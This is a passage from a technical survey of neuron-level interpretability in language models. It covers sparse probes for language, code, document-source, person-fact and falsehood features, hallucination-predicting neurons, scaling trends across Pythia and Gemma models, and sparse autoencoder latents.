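Two-word phrases suit shared neurons because each one is rare and no two can end at the same token. Gurnee and colleagues expected dedicated neurons to suit context features, which describe a whole passage, for example by its language. A context feature affects the prediction of nearly every token, so interference would do widespread harm. Such a feature also may not be a clean yes-or-no property. The neurons they found for context features are among the best candidates for dedicated neurons in a language model.

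### Probing whole passages

They used three datasets of 512-token passages, each with nine classes.

| Property | Classes | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language | Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Swedish | 28,084, from European Parliament proceedings |
| Programming language | C, C++, Go, HTML, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, XML | 5,397, from GitHub files |
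| Document source | arXiv, Enron emails, FreeLaw, GitHub, Hacker News, PubMed abstracts, Stack Exchange, US patents, Wikipedia | 8,413, from the models' test data |

Each probe separates one class from the other eight, so about a ninth of the examples are positive, and a probe that labels every example positive gets an F1 of 0.2.

These probes average each neuron's activation over the passage, which can greatly raise the score at k=1. Suppose a neuron has d′ = 0.2 for French on single tokens, so a probe reading one token would be right only 54% of the time. If the tokens in a passage varied independently, averaging 512 of them would multiply d′ by √512 ≈ 22.6 and raise accuracy to 99%. In practice, tokens from the same passage share a topic and style, so they don't vary independently. A correlation of just 0.01 between them would reduce accuracy to 82%, according to the earlier formula for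 shared noise with tokens in place of neurons.

A neuron that fires only on French nouns would do even better. Suppose a fifth of French tokens are nouns, and the neuron's activation is 1 on those and 0 on everything else. Its average activation is about 0.2 for a French passage and 0 for any other, so a 1-sparse probe would make almost no mistakes. A neuron that fires on every French token would get the same score. The two are easy to tell apart on single tokens, because the noun neuron has a recall of only 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33.

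### The French and Go neurons, token by token

Gurnee and colleagues therefore recorded the activation of their best neurons on every token and compared the values inside and outside the target context. The French neuron was active on French tokens in general and mostly inactive elsewhere. They found similar neurons for Go code and US patents.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the same token in different contexts. Many programming languages have a "return" keyword, but one neuron in the seventh layer of Pythia 1B activates on it only in Go code. Since the token is identical in each language, the neuron's activation must depend on the surrounding text. They suggest that such neurons help the model work out what a token means when its meaning differs between languages.

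Some programming languages may lack dedicated neurons. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports language-specific neurons in Llama 3.1 for most programming languages, but not for Java or C#, which closely resemble other languages.

The neurons don't match human labels exactly. The French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons don't fire on comments. All the natural-language passages in the datasets are parliamentary proceedings, so a neuron for French political speech would score as well as one for French in general.

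### Switching a neuron off

The same researchers set a neuron's activation to zero and measured how much the model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, rose. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, switching off the French neuron raised the loss on French by 8% on average and hardly affected other languages. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, switching off one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. That figure may not be for French, since the context neurons they show from the larger model all track document sources.

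The larger model has 43 times as many neurons, and the effect was one-fortieth as large. We would expect roughly this if the same work were spread over proportionally more neurons, though two data points are too few to establish it.

A neuron can be dedicated to a language even if removing its signal barely raises the loss, because dedication is about what makes the neuron fire, and the rise in loss also depends on how much the rest of the network relies on it. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) followed a German neuron through the training of the 70-million-parameter model. Their probe read single tokens, half of them German and half English. The neuron's F1 had reached 0.9 by checkpoint 13 (checkpoints are copies of the model saved during training) and 0.97 by checkpoint 30. But replacing its activation with its average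 on English text raised the loss on German by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20, compared with over 10% at checkpoint 100. By then, neurons in later layers that continue common German phrases had come to depend on it.

A large effect from switching off a neuron doesn't show that the neuron is dedicated to one feature either. If the French neuron also responded to a hundred rare chemical names, switching it off would still raise the loss on French by 8%.

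The effect of ablating neurons also depends on the replacement value. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes 188 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B whose activations on English overlap very little with their activations on six other languages. Setting all 188 to zero raised the loss on English by 0.011, while setting them to their averages on the other languages raised it by 1.466. Most of these neurons are already close to zero on English and active on the other languages, so zeroing them changes little. A 1-sparse probe could still identify English accurately from such a neuron by giving it a negative weight, even though the neuron doesn't fire for English.

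### The neuron for arXiv titles

Gurnee and colleagues also show that a very good score can mislead. They probed for tokens in the titles of arXiv papers, using random tokens from elsewhere as negatives, and found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95. But less than half of its activations across the documents were on titles, and most of the rest were on section headings.

Both results can be true, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the first 1,024 tokens of a typical paper include 15 title tokens and 20 heading tokens, and the neuron fires on those 35 tokens and no others. A probing dataset of 1,000 tokens with 260 from titles would have 740 random negatives, and only about 15 of those would come from headings.

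| Where the neuron is tested | Title tokens | Heading tokens | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing dataset, random negatives | 260 | 15 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| The documents themselves | 15 | 20 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Probing dataset, half the negatives from headings | 260 | 370 | 0.41 | 0.58 |

Headings are rare among non-title tokens, so a random test sample contains almost none. The last row shows that a researcher who thought of headings in advance could have caught the problem with the probe alone. The neuron may well be dedicated to titles and headings together rather than titles alone.

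### What a claim of dedication needs

A probe's score at k=1 measures only how well one neuron separates the feature from the negatives in the test set. To call that neuron dedicated, a researcher also has to measure its precision on a broad sample of text in natural proportions, including kinds of text that nobody labeled.

A neuron that separates one language from the others in a dataset may also respond to languages the dataset leaves out. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for the opposites of six words in nine languages, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to each answer. Hundreds of neurons strongly encoded the language, and many separated one language's six prompts perfectly from the other 48. A neuron with random scores would do that about once in 26 million tries, so this isn't luck. But one neuron that perfectly picked out German was automatically described as responding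 to Dutch articles and conjunctions, and none of the prompts were in Dutch. Quirke and colleagues' German probe has a similar gap, since its only negative examples were in English.

Even a random sample of broad text can miss a neuron's rare triggers. If a neuron never fires on non-French text in a random sample of a million tokens, we can be 95% confident that it fires on fewer than about three non-French tokens per million. If French also makes up 1% of all text and the neuron fires on all of it, its precision is above 99.9%. But a rate of three per million could come from 3,000 unrelated triggers that each occur once in a billion tokens, so a neuron can be almost perfectly precise and still be extremely polysemantic.

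To find such triggers, Gurnee and colleagues recommend taking kinds of text that are unlikely to contain French and reading the examples that activate the neuron most. Random samples and per-token averages will probably miss these triggers.

The remaining check is whether other neurons detect French equally well. If they do, the first neuron is still dedicated to French, but it would be wrong to say that the model keeps French in one place. As with redundant copies, we can look for these neurons by deleting the best one and searching again. Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons that reached an F1 of at least 0.85 for German at some point in training. Most lost this ability soon afterwards, and switching them off mostly had no noticeable effect.

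Newer models seem to have many neurons for each language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* lists 780 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that distinguish French from the six other languages, though the number depends on a chosen cutoff. Only 27 distinguish Chinese alone, while 232 distinguish Chinese and Japanese together from the rest. A 1-sparse probe for Chinese would probably do well using one of those 232 neurons if the test set had no Japanese.

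Even with all this evidence, Gurnee and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to prove that the neuron is dedicated to French. Researchers would have to define French precisely enough to settle cases such as French names in English text, then check the neuron against that definition over billions of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues also have a theoretical reason for doubt: even a common and important feature probably has some rare features that hardly ever occur alongside it, and a network can store those in the same neuron with little harm to its performance.

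### Measuring selectivity across many concepts

A 1-sparse probe uses the single neuron that best predicts a given feature, but whether that neuron is dedicated to the feature depends on how it responds to many others. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, measured dedication without training probes. They studied TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, using records of hospital emergency department visits. The concepts they tested were diagnoses, from specific conditions to broad groups such as transport accidents. Their units were the 192 coordinates of each of 12 layers' output vectors, 2,304 in all, which aren't neurons in the sense used here.

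For each unit and diagnosis, they computed the mutual information between the unit's activation and whether the patient had the diagnosis. Let p be the share of all units that have at least as much information about that diagnosis as this one. Then

surprisal = −ln p

selectivity = surprisal for this diagnosis / sum of the unit's surprisals for all diagnoses

Surprisal is the measure of saliency. The best unit for a diagnosis always has p = 1/2,304 and a surprisal of 7.74. A selectivity of 1 would mean that the unit ranked last for every other diagnosis.

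Most units scored low on both measures. For each prediction task, the table shows the pair that Knauer and Rodner selected as the best compromise between the two measures. The ranks follow from the surprisals they report.

| Prediction task | Diagnosis group | Unit's rank for that group | Selectivity | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital malformations | 5th | 0.73 | Yes |
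| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 7th | 0.62 | Yes |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 7th | 0.53 | No |
| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 1st | 0.30 | No |

No unit had a selectivity above 0.73, so they concluded that they had found moderately selective units but no grandmother cells. The ranks support this conclusion, since four other units had at least as much information about congenital malformations as the most selective unit did, and the only unit that ranked first for its diagnosis wasn't very selective.

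Knauer and Rodner also report that their search outperformed single-unit probes on these two measures. It could not have done worse, because it covered every pair of unit and diagnosis, including those the probes picked. The measures also depend only on ranks, so even if every unit were nearly useless for predicting a diagnosis, the best one would still have a surprisal of 7.74. Selectivity therefore can't replace a probe's score on held-out data, though it does penalise a unit for responding to other diagnoses, which a probe for a single diagnosis may not do.

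## Facts about people and false statements: gradual gains with several explanations

A single neuron can often detect the language of a text almost perfectly, but for many other features a probe's accuracy keeps rising as it uses more neurons. For facts about people, the gains may come from composition, because the label is often a union or an intersection of simpler features. Probes for false statements also improve gradually, but the reasons are harder to determine.

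### Athletes: a union of sports

Gurnee and colleagues took facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, and searched the models' test data for passages that mention those people. They cut each passage off at the person's name and used no name more than three times, so a probe couldn't do well by recognising a few celebrities. They probed activations only on the surname, because first names often give away a person's sex.

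The labels included five kinds of athlete: American football, soccer, baseball, basketball and ice hockey players. Suppose a layer has a perfect detector for each sport but no neuron for athletes in general, and the five sports are equally common in the test set. A probe that reads k of the detectors finds k/5 of the athletes and never raises a false alarm, so

F1 = 2(k/5) / (1 + k/5) = 2k/(k + 5)

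| Neurons (k) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F1 rises over five steps, although every neuron has a single meaning and there is no superposition. The curve also depends on the mix of sports. If 80% of the athletes were soccer players, the soccer neuron alone would reach an F1 of 0.89, and a researcher could easily mistake it for an athlete neuron.

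Gurnee and colleagues suggest distinguishing a union from superposition by checking which neurons fire together. In the union, a baseball player activates the baseball neuron and none of the other four. In the superposed code for "social security", all three neurons fire whenever the phrase occurs. A researcher can therefore count how many of the probe's k neurons fire on each positive example, which should be about one for a union and close to k for superposition.

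This co-activation test can be ambiguous in real layers. If a layer has two near-identical baseball neurons, both will fire for a baseball player even though "athlete" is still a union. The layer might also store each sport in superposition across a different group of neurons. Breaking the counts down by sport helps show whether athletes in different sports activate different neurons.

The neurons may not match the labels either. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations for each token in the vocabulary, the athlete neurons responded to almost anything about their sport, not just players' names. The hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada, so a Canadian baseball player might activate two of the five athlete neurons.

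### Living female soccer players: an intersection

The same researchers found individual neurons for a person's sex and for whether the person is alive. Suppose a layer has perfect neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer". In the test set, a fifth of the people play soccer, half are alive, half are women, and the three properties are independent.

A probe for "living female soccer player" that uses only the soccer neuron finds every positive example, but only a quarter of the examples it labels positive are correct, so its F1 is 0.40. Adding the "living" neuron raises precision to a half and F1 to 0.67. With the "female" neuron as well, the probe can require all three to fire, and F1 reaches 1.00.

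The co-activation test fails here, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. All three neurons fire on every positive example, just as they would in superposition.

One alternative is to probe for each part separately. If one of the three neurons detects living people almost perfectly, another detects women and the third detects soccer players, then the intersection of these three features explains the curve without superposition.

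A stronger test uses examples that differ from the target in only one part. The table compares the intersection to three polysemantic neurons, A, B and C, each of which responds to the whole combination and also to unrelated things.

| Person | "Living", "female" and "soccer" neurons | Neurons A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Living female soccer player | on, on, on | on, on, on |
| Dead female soccer player | off, on, on | off, off, off |
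| Living male soccer player | on, off, on | off, off, off |
| Living female singer | on, on, off | off, off, off |

In the intersection, each change silences one neuron, and we can predict which, whereas any change in superposition silences all three. The near misses for two-word phrases worked the same way.

Collecting such examples for people takes some care. For instance, most well-known female soccer players are still alive, so a neuron for women's soccer could look like a neuron for living players unless the dataset includes enough of the rarer combinations. The parts may also be in different layers, in which case a probe on one layer would miss some of them.

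Even a neuron that cleanly tracks one of these facts may contribute little to the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues switched off individual neurons for sex, occupation and being alive, but this had very little effect when they prompted the model to classify people by the same properties. Either the model had computed the fact earlier and the neuron merely responded to it, or other neurons could compensate for the missing one.

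### What precision and recall reveal about a single neuron

As with French, precision and recall at k=1 can suggest whether a neuron responds to a narrower category than the label, like a baseball neuron for "athlete", or a broader one, like the soccer neuron for "living female soccer player".

Two neurons in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model are grammatical examples of this. A probe for passive verbs found a neuron with high recall but low precision. It fires on all passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles that modify a noun, as in "the letter written yesterday". A probe for verbs in general found a neuron with high precision but low recall. It fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or several other kinds.

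More neurons could help both probes even without superposition. The passive-verb probe could give a negative weight to a neuron that responds to prepositions, which would remove some false positives. The general verb probe could add a neuron that responds to passive verbs.

A polysemantic neuron can also have high recall and low precision, so it is important to check whether its false positives are related to the label, as the prepositions are.

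Ordinary noise can also produce the same pattern. Gurnee and colleagues trained their probes with balanced class weights, which make positive and negative examples count equally in total even when positives are rarer. If a fifth of the examples are positive and the threshold is halfway between the two means, a neuron that responds to exactly the right feature but noisily, with d′ = 2, has a recall of 0.84 and a precision of only 0.57. The neuron looks too broad, although it is only noisy. The same effect may also partly explain why all the neurons for two-word phrases had higher recall than precision.

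### False statements

Gurnee and colleagues hoped to find a neuron for falsehood, but probes with few neurons did quite badly on CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements with true and false endings. Accuracy kept rising until about k=1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer.

The rise may have stopped there only because the probe had no more neurons to use. If the researchers kept only the 1,024 most promising neurons per layer, as in their other experiments, the curve doesn't show whether a 2,000-neuron probe would have done better.

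They suspect that the probe picks up a pattern of "confusion or dissonance" that follows an unexpected ending, rather than a feature for falsehood itself. Such a signal could be extremely weak in each neuron. If half the statements are false, 90% accuracy requires a d′ of 2.56. If 1,024 independent neurons contributed equally, each would need a d′ of only 0.08. A probe using one such neuron would be 51.6% accurate, and a probe using eight would be about 54.5% accurate.

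A small model suggests how this kind of signal might arise. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained transformers on sequences of two invented facts, each consisting of a subject and an attribute. The two attributes were either both correct or both random, so a model that can tell whether the first is correct can better predict the second. They also found some evidence that false statements cluster in news articles, where two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

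In their simplest model, the vector after the first fact contains a term for the correct attribute minus a term for the attribute that appeared, along with similar terms for the subject. These terms largely cancel after a true statement, but after a false one they remain and make the vector longer. Normalisation then divides the vector by its length, so any component common to all statements becomes smaller after a false one. A linear probe can detect that shrinkage, but without normalisation no linear probe can separate true statements from false ones.

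If large models do something similar, many neurons could carry a little information about falsehood. The leftover terms would vary from fact to fact, while the shrinkage would affect everything else slightly. This fits the idea that the probe detects a mismatch, but it also makes mismatch harder to distinguish from falsehood. In the small model, a "true" attribute is the one that usually follows the subject in the training data, and the model uses the mismatch to lower its confidence in the next attribute.

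The falsehood label could also combine several features. CounterFact covers many kinds of fact, and a model might have different neurons for a wrong capital city and a wrong native language. If so, the accuracy of a probe trained on one kind of fact should level off at a much smaller k. To check whether the probe detects falsehood or surprise, a researcher could test it on surprising true statements and on false statements that many people believe.

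Sparse probes also did poorly on prefixes and suffixes, while a dense probe was fairly accurate. Gurnee and colleagues think the model doesn't need neurons for these features, because each token's vector already contains the information.

### How many neurons predict a wrong answer?

More recent studies mostly ask whether the model's own answer to a question is wrong. Researchers call a fluent but false answer a hallucination.

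In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons can predict hallucinations. For each of six models, they chose 1,000 trivia questions that the model answered correctly ten times out of ten and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output during the answer, then used an L1 penalty to select neurons. On new trivia questions, half of which the model answered wrongly, the selected neurons gave 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons.

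Even a tiny percentage can be a lot of neurons. The 0.035% selected in Mistral 7B comes to about 160 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same total, the method selected only about nine. Gao and colleagues tuned the penalty partly to limit the damage to the model when they suppressed the selected neurons, so these counts aren't minimums. *Truth Neurons* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which a strict cutoff leaves too few neurons for suppression to have much effect, while a loose one includes neurons that the model needs to follow instructions.

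*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* repeats the search with stricter labels and finds even smaller sets. Nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B gave an AUC of 0.81 on trivia questions. But the choice of neurons was partly arbitrary. Of the 22 neurons selected across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the selected set. The selection also changed considerably when the researchers resampled the training data. The questions were easier to separate than usual, because the dataset excluded every question the model answered correctly only some of the time.

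The best evidence on the effect of k itself comes from Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi's *NeuroActiSep* (2026). They measured neuron activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer. They ranked neurons on questions based on CounterFact, pairing each wrong answer with a right answer to the same type of question so that question type couldn't reveal which answers were right. They then trained probes on trivia questions, using from one neuron to 1% of the model's neurons.

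Probe performance rose quickly over the first few hundred neurons and peaked at 512 in one model and 256 in the other two. A probe on 16 neurons did better than a linear probe on the whole residual stream at the final layer, which had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.76. Random neurons from the same layers did worse on average, especially in the smallest sets, but the gap narrowed as the number of neurons grew. On the CounterFact questions, several thousand random neurons did slightly better than the same number of top-ranked ones. The lowest-ranked neurons stayed close to chance, so the signal isn't in every neuron.

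These results still show no sign of a dedicated neuron for falsehood, but a small set of neurons can predict wrong answers moderately well, and many other sets could replace it. The gradual gains fit many noisy, overlapping neurons better than a code that needs one particular group. However, predicting an error before the answer is a different task from recognising a false statement, and a probe could predict errors partly by detecting that a question is about something obscure.

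Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found a similar curve for medical questions. Selected neurons beat random ones mainly below k=50, and the two were about equal by k=300. They concluded that the signal is distributed and redundant. However, they combined four datasets with very different error rates. BioMistral, for example, got 61% of the questions wrong in one and 4.5% in another. We can use their counts to calculate the AUC of a detector that uses only which dataset a question came from.

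| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Whole layer | Dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.72 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 | 0.67 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, predicting from the dataset alone works almost as well as the probe. Within the two datasets of medical exam questions, the probes' AUC for these models was only 0.58 to 0.61. Their curves may therefore mostly show that many neurons carry information about the type of question. Llama's result is more convincing, since the AUC within those two datasets was 0.79 and 0.86.

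Hallucination could also consist of several kinds of error. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained sparse probes in five models on six subjects, including law, science and computer code. The probes' average AUC was 0.783 on the subject used for training and 0.563 on the others. They inferred that each subject has its own hallucination neurons.

But some of their tasks, such as judging whether code is vulnerable, allow only a few answers. If a model is wrong mostly when it answers "yes", a probe can predict errors just by detecting a "yes". That signal may be useless or misleading on another task, which could explain why one probe trained on code had an AUC of 0.21 on moral questions, far worse than guessing.

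Different neurons can also carry the same signal. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, none of the neurons selected for general web questions were also selected for biomedical questions. Yet the probe trained on the web questions reached an AUC of 0.81 on the biomedical ones.

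## The same features in small and large models

A feature that is spread over many neurons in a small model may have its own neuron in a large one, or vice versa. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such changes by comparing accuracy curves across the seven Pythia models. The research group EleutherAI trained all seven on the same text in the same order, so they differ mainly in size. The smallest has 6 layers and 12,288 neurons in total, and the largest has 32 layers and 524,288 neurons.

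### Three patterns in the Pythia models

For each feature and layer, the researchers trained a probe on the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences. They then repeatedly kept the neurons with the largest weights and retrained on only those, recording scores from k=256 down to k=1. For each model, they took the F1 of the best layer, then averaged over families of related features, such as the nine programming languages.

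Probes needed fewer neurons in larger models to detect programming languages and facts about people. For parts of speech and two-word phrases, probe accuracy at each number of neurons barely changed with model size. For some of the simplest text features, probes seemed to need the fewest neurons in the smallest models. Within a family, some features had a neuron that detected them well only in models above a certain size, and many stayed the same or changed in no clear pattern.

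Large models have an advantage in this comparison because the search covers more neurons. Suppose each neuron's d′ for a feature is a random draw from the same bell curve in every model. The best of 524,288 neurons would then typically have a d′ about 20% higher than the best of 12,288. If the small model's best neuron had d′ = 2, accuracy at k=1 would be 0.84 in the small model and 0.88 in the large one, even though both encode the feature in the same way. But this advantage applies to every family, so it can't explain why the families differ. It also makes the result for simple text features more striking, since the small models did better with fewer neurons to choose from.

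A larger model may also represent a feature better overall. If the smallest model barely distinguishes hockey players from baseball players, its probes will do badly at every k. A larger model would then reach any given F1 with fewer neurons, even if its best neuron held the same share of the layer's information. A researcher can separate this effect from greater concentration in single neurons by comparing each model's score at k=1 with its score at k=256.

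### Rarer features and finer neurons

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that two processes have opposite effects. The first is that larger models learn rarer features. Under a hypothesis called the quantization model of scaling, models learn features in order of how much each one reduces loss, and larger models learn more of them. Parts of speech and common phrases are useful enough for even the smallest model to learn, so their curves look similar at every size. Facts about people come later in this order, so only larger models have neurons for them.

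The other process is splitting, in which several specific neurons in a larger model replace one general neuron in a smaller one. The researchers give the example of a neuron for words in capital letters, which in a larger model might become separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet.

As an invented example of how this changes the curve, suppose that 50% of the capitalised tokens in a test set are abbreviations, 25% are Python constants, 15% are headings and 10% are shouting. The small model has one neuron that detects all capitalised tokens perfectly, and the large model has a separate perfect neuron for each of the four uses. The table gives the F1 of the best probe.

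| Label | Small model, k=1 | Large model, k=1 | Large model, k=2 | Large model, k=3 | Large model, k=4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Python constant | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The larger model seems to use a more distributed code for the label "all capitals", although each of its neurons is more specific. It also seems to have gained a dedicated neuron for the label "Python constant". Any trend with model size may therefore depend on how broad the researcher's labels are.

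Gurnee and colleagues suggest splitting as an explanation but did not test it directly. As a test, they propose training a probe to predict a general neuron's activation from the sum of a few more specific neurons' activations. If splitting is right, the activation of the small model's capitals neuron should closely match the summed activations of several neurons in the large model, and usually only one of those neurons should be active at a time.

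Another possible explanation for the capitals result is that, as with prefixes and suffixes, a token's vector already shows whether the token is in capitals, so the model may not need neurons for this. The residual stream has 512 dimensions in the smallest Pythia model and 4,096 in the largest, so larger models have more room to store such properties without using neurons.

### Typical neurons and the best neurons

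Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about the same models. They took 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models and scored every activation z by

(z − mean)² / variance

using the neuron's mean and variance over all inputs. A neuron that ignores the labels averages 1 on every class. With nine equally common classes, a neuron that is on for one class and off for the rest averages 8 on that class. For each neuron, the researchers found the class with the highest average and measured how far its scores differed from the scores on all inputs. The difference shrank as models grew, for natural languages, programming languages and document sources alike. They concluded that larger models are less monosemantic.

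Both results can be true, because one describes typical neurons and the other describes the best ones. The number of selective neurons may grow more slowly than the total, as it did in the vision models that Dravid and colleagues studied. If it grew in Pythia as the total to the power 0.6, the largest model would have about 9.5 times as many selective neurons as the smallest. But it has 43 times as many neurons in total, so the selective share would be less than a quarter of that in the smallest model. A search for the best neuron would therefore have more good candidates in the largest model, even though a random sample of the same size would tend to contain fewer.

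The scores also depend on the fixed list of classes. A neuron that responds only to chess notation gets a low score for programming languages. If larger models use more of their neurons for rare features, the average score will fall even if each of those neurons has a single meaning.

### More parameters or sparser routing

Mixtures of experts are harder to compare by size because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion per token, with OLMo-7B, an ordinary model that uses all 7 billion. Probes did better on OLMoE, so the researchers attributed the difference to sparse routing rather than the number of parameters.

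However, OLMoE has about 1.05 million neurons (16 layers, each with 64 experts of 1,024 neurons), while OLMo-7B has about 352,000. The search also covered 1,024 experts in OLMoE but only 32 layers in OLMo-7B.

Choosing the best of so many experts can inflate a score. The researchers collected 5,000 tokens per feature and kept a quarter for testing. An average OLMoE expert receives an eighth of all tokens, which leaves about 156 test tokens. If every probe in both models were really 90% accurate and the researchers chose the best one by its test score, the best of 1,024 experts would score about 97% by luck, while the best of 32 layers, each tested on 1,250 tokens, would score about 92%. Another problem is that each expert's probe only has to classify the tokens that the router sends to that expert.

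*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) reports a similar advantage for mixtures of experts on personalisation features, with a wide gap at k=1. That comparison matched models by the number of parameters active per token, so it can't separate the effect of routing from that of total size either.

### Circuits in a newer model

Newer research on larger models mostly examines which units affect the output. One common approach uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active units, or latents, from a large dictionary. Researchers had often assumed that a circuit, the set of units responsible for some behaviour, would be much smaller if it were made of latents instead of neurons.

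Arora and colleagues tested this on singular and plural verbs in Llama 3.1 8B. When they ranked units with integrated gradients, a standard method, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than SAE circuits. The difference disappeared when they used RelP, a better method that estimates each unit's effect from a single backward pass through the model, treating the nonlinear parts as linear.

Another experiment used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Rescaling a single neuron's activation changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. So at least some individual neurons in a model of this size have a large and understandable effect.

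This is only indirect support for the idea that larger models have more dedicated neurons. A circuit contains the neurons that matter for one narrow choice, and each of them may do unrelated things in other text. For example, the three neurons that together isolate "social security" would make a very small circuit, but all three are polysemantic. The main experiments also compare neurons with latents in one model, so they don't establish a trend with size. Llama also differs from Pythia in that its neurons are gated, meaning each one multiplies two different values computed from the input. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may have let models represent more features without losing sparsity.

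### Transcoder latents that match neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared models of different sizes. Like a neuron, a transcoder latent has one direction that describes which inputs activate it and another that describes what it adds to the layer's output, so they looked for latents whose two directions closely match those of the same neuron. A gated neuron can have positive or negative activations, so they treated it as two units, one for each sign.

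They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Their cutoff was 0.6 or 0.7, far above what random directions would produce. The table shows their results for four Gemma 3 models. The last column shows what the dictionary share would be if every neuron had exactly two matching latents.

| Model | Share of activations, one late layer (cutoff 0.6) | Share of activations, first half of layers (0.7) | Share of activations, second half (0.7) | Share of dictionary, second half (0.7) | Two latents per neuron |
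|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 57.9% | 27% | 48% | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.8% | 22% | 53% | 7.2% | 7.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.7% | 12% | 43% | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8% | 22% | 55% | 17.7% | 16.4% |

In the layer two-thirds of the way through each model, matching latents account for a steadily larger share of activations as the models grow. That share does not grow steadily when it is averaged over the second half of the layers with the stricter cutoff. Matching latents do make up a larger share of the dictionary in larger models, but the transcoders all have about 262,000 latents, while larger models have more neurons to match. A constant two matching latents per neuron would produce nearly the same increase.

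The difference between early and late layers is clearer. In Gemma 3 4B, matching latents are almost absent from the earliest layers and make up more than half of activations by the middle of the model. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that early layers represent phrases with shared neurons, while middle layers have neurons that look dedicated to a language or a type of document.

The matches are unlikely to be accidents of training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. At a width of 262,000 latents, about 89% of the latents that matched a neuron reappeared in the other transcoder, compared with about 3% of the rest. However, a different training method produced many recurring latents that matched no neuron, so transcoders can also learn stable structures other than neurons.

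Still, a neuron that matches a latent isn't necessarily dedicated to that feature. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a matching latent was typically active only about a third as often as its neuron. When a language model judged examples of each unit's strongest activations, neurons seemed about as coherent as latents, but they did noticeably worse when the examples came from their whole activation range. A k-sparse probe also reads the whole range, so a neuron with a matching latent could still do poorly at k=1. The reverse happened in the bigram test described earlier, where neurons scored well without being dedicated to the phrase.

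The same researchers' neuron probes on 113 classification tasks are the closest modern counterpart to the Pythia curves. Average AUC rose from 0.837 in Qwen 3 1.7B to 0.876 in Qwen 3 8B at k=1, and from 0.886 to 0.921 at k=16. Under the bell-curve model, one neuron provides about two-thirds of the d′² of sixteen neurons in both Qwen models, and the proportion is almost the same in the smaller and larger Gemma 3 and Llama models they tested. On average, then, these features were easier to detect in the larger models at every k, but they were not concentrated in fewer neurons.

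## Sparse autoencoder latents: a jump from one latent to two

Training a network doesn't guarantee that any of its neurons will match a researcher's label. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the hope that each latent will stand for one feature. If that works, a probe should do about as well with one latent as with many. If accuracy instead jumps when the probe is allowed a second latent (from k=1 to k=2), either the SAE has failed to give the feature its own latent or the label covers more than one feature.

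For an activation vector a, an SAE computes the latents f and the reconstruction â:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises the reconstruction error while holding most latents at zero, either by penalising their total activation (an L1 penalty) or by keeping only the largest few (a TopK SAE).

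Probing an SAE involves two kinds of sparsity. The first is k, the number of latents the probe may read, which the researcher chooses after the SAE is trained. The second is L0, the average number of latents active on an input, which is a property of the SAE. A probe with k=1 can read an SAE with an L0 of 100. Papers on TopK SAEs often use k for the number of active latents, but here it always means the number the probe may read.

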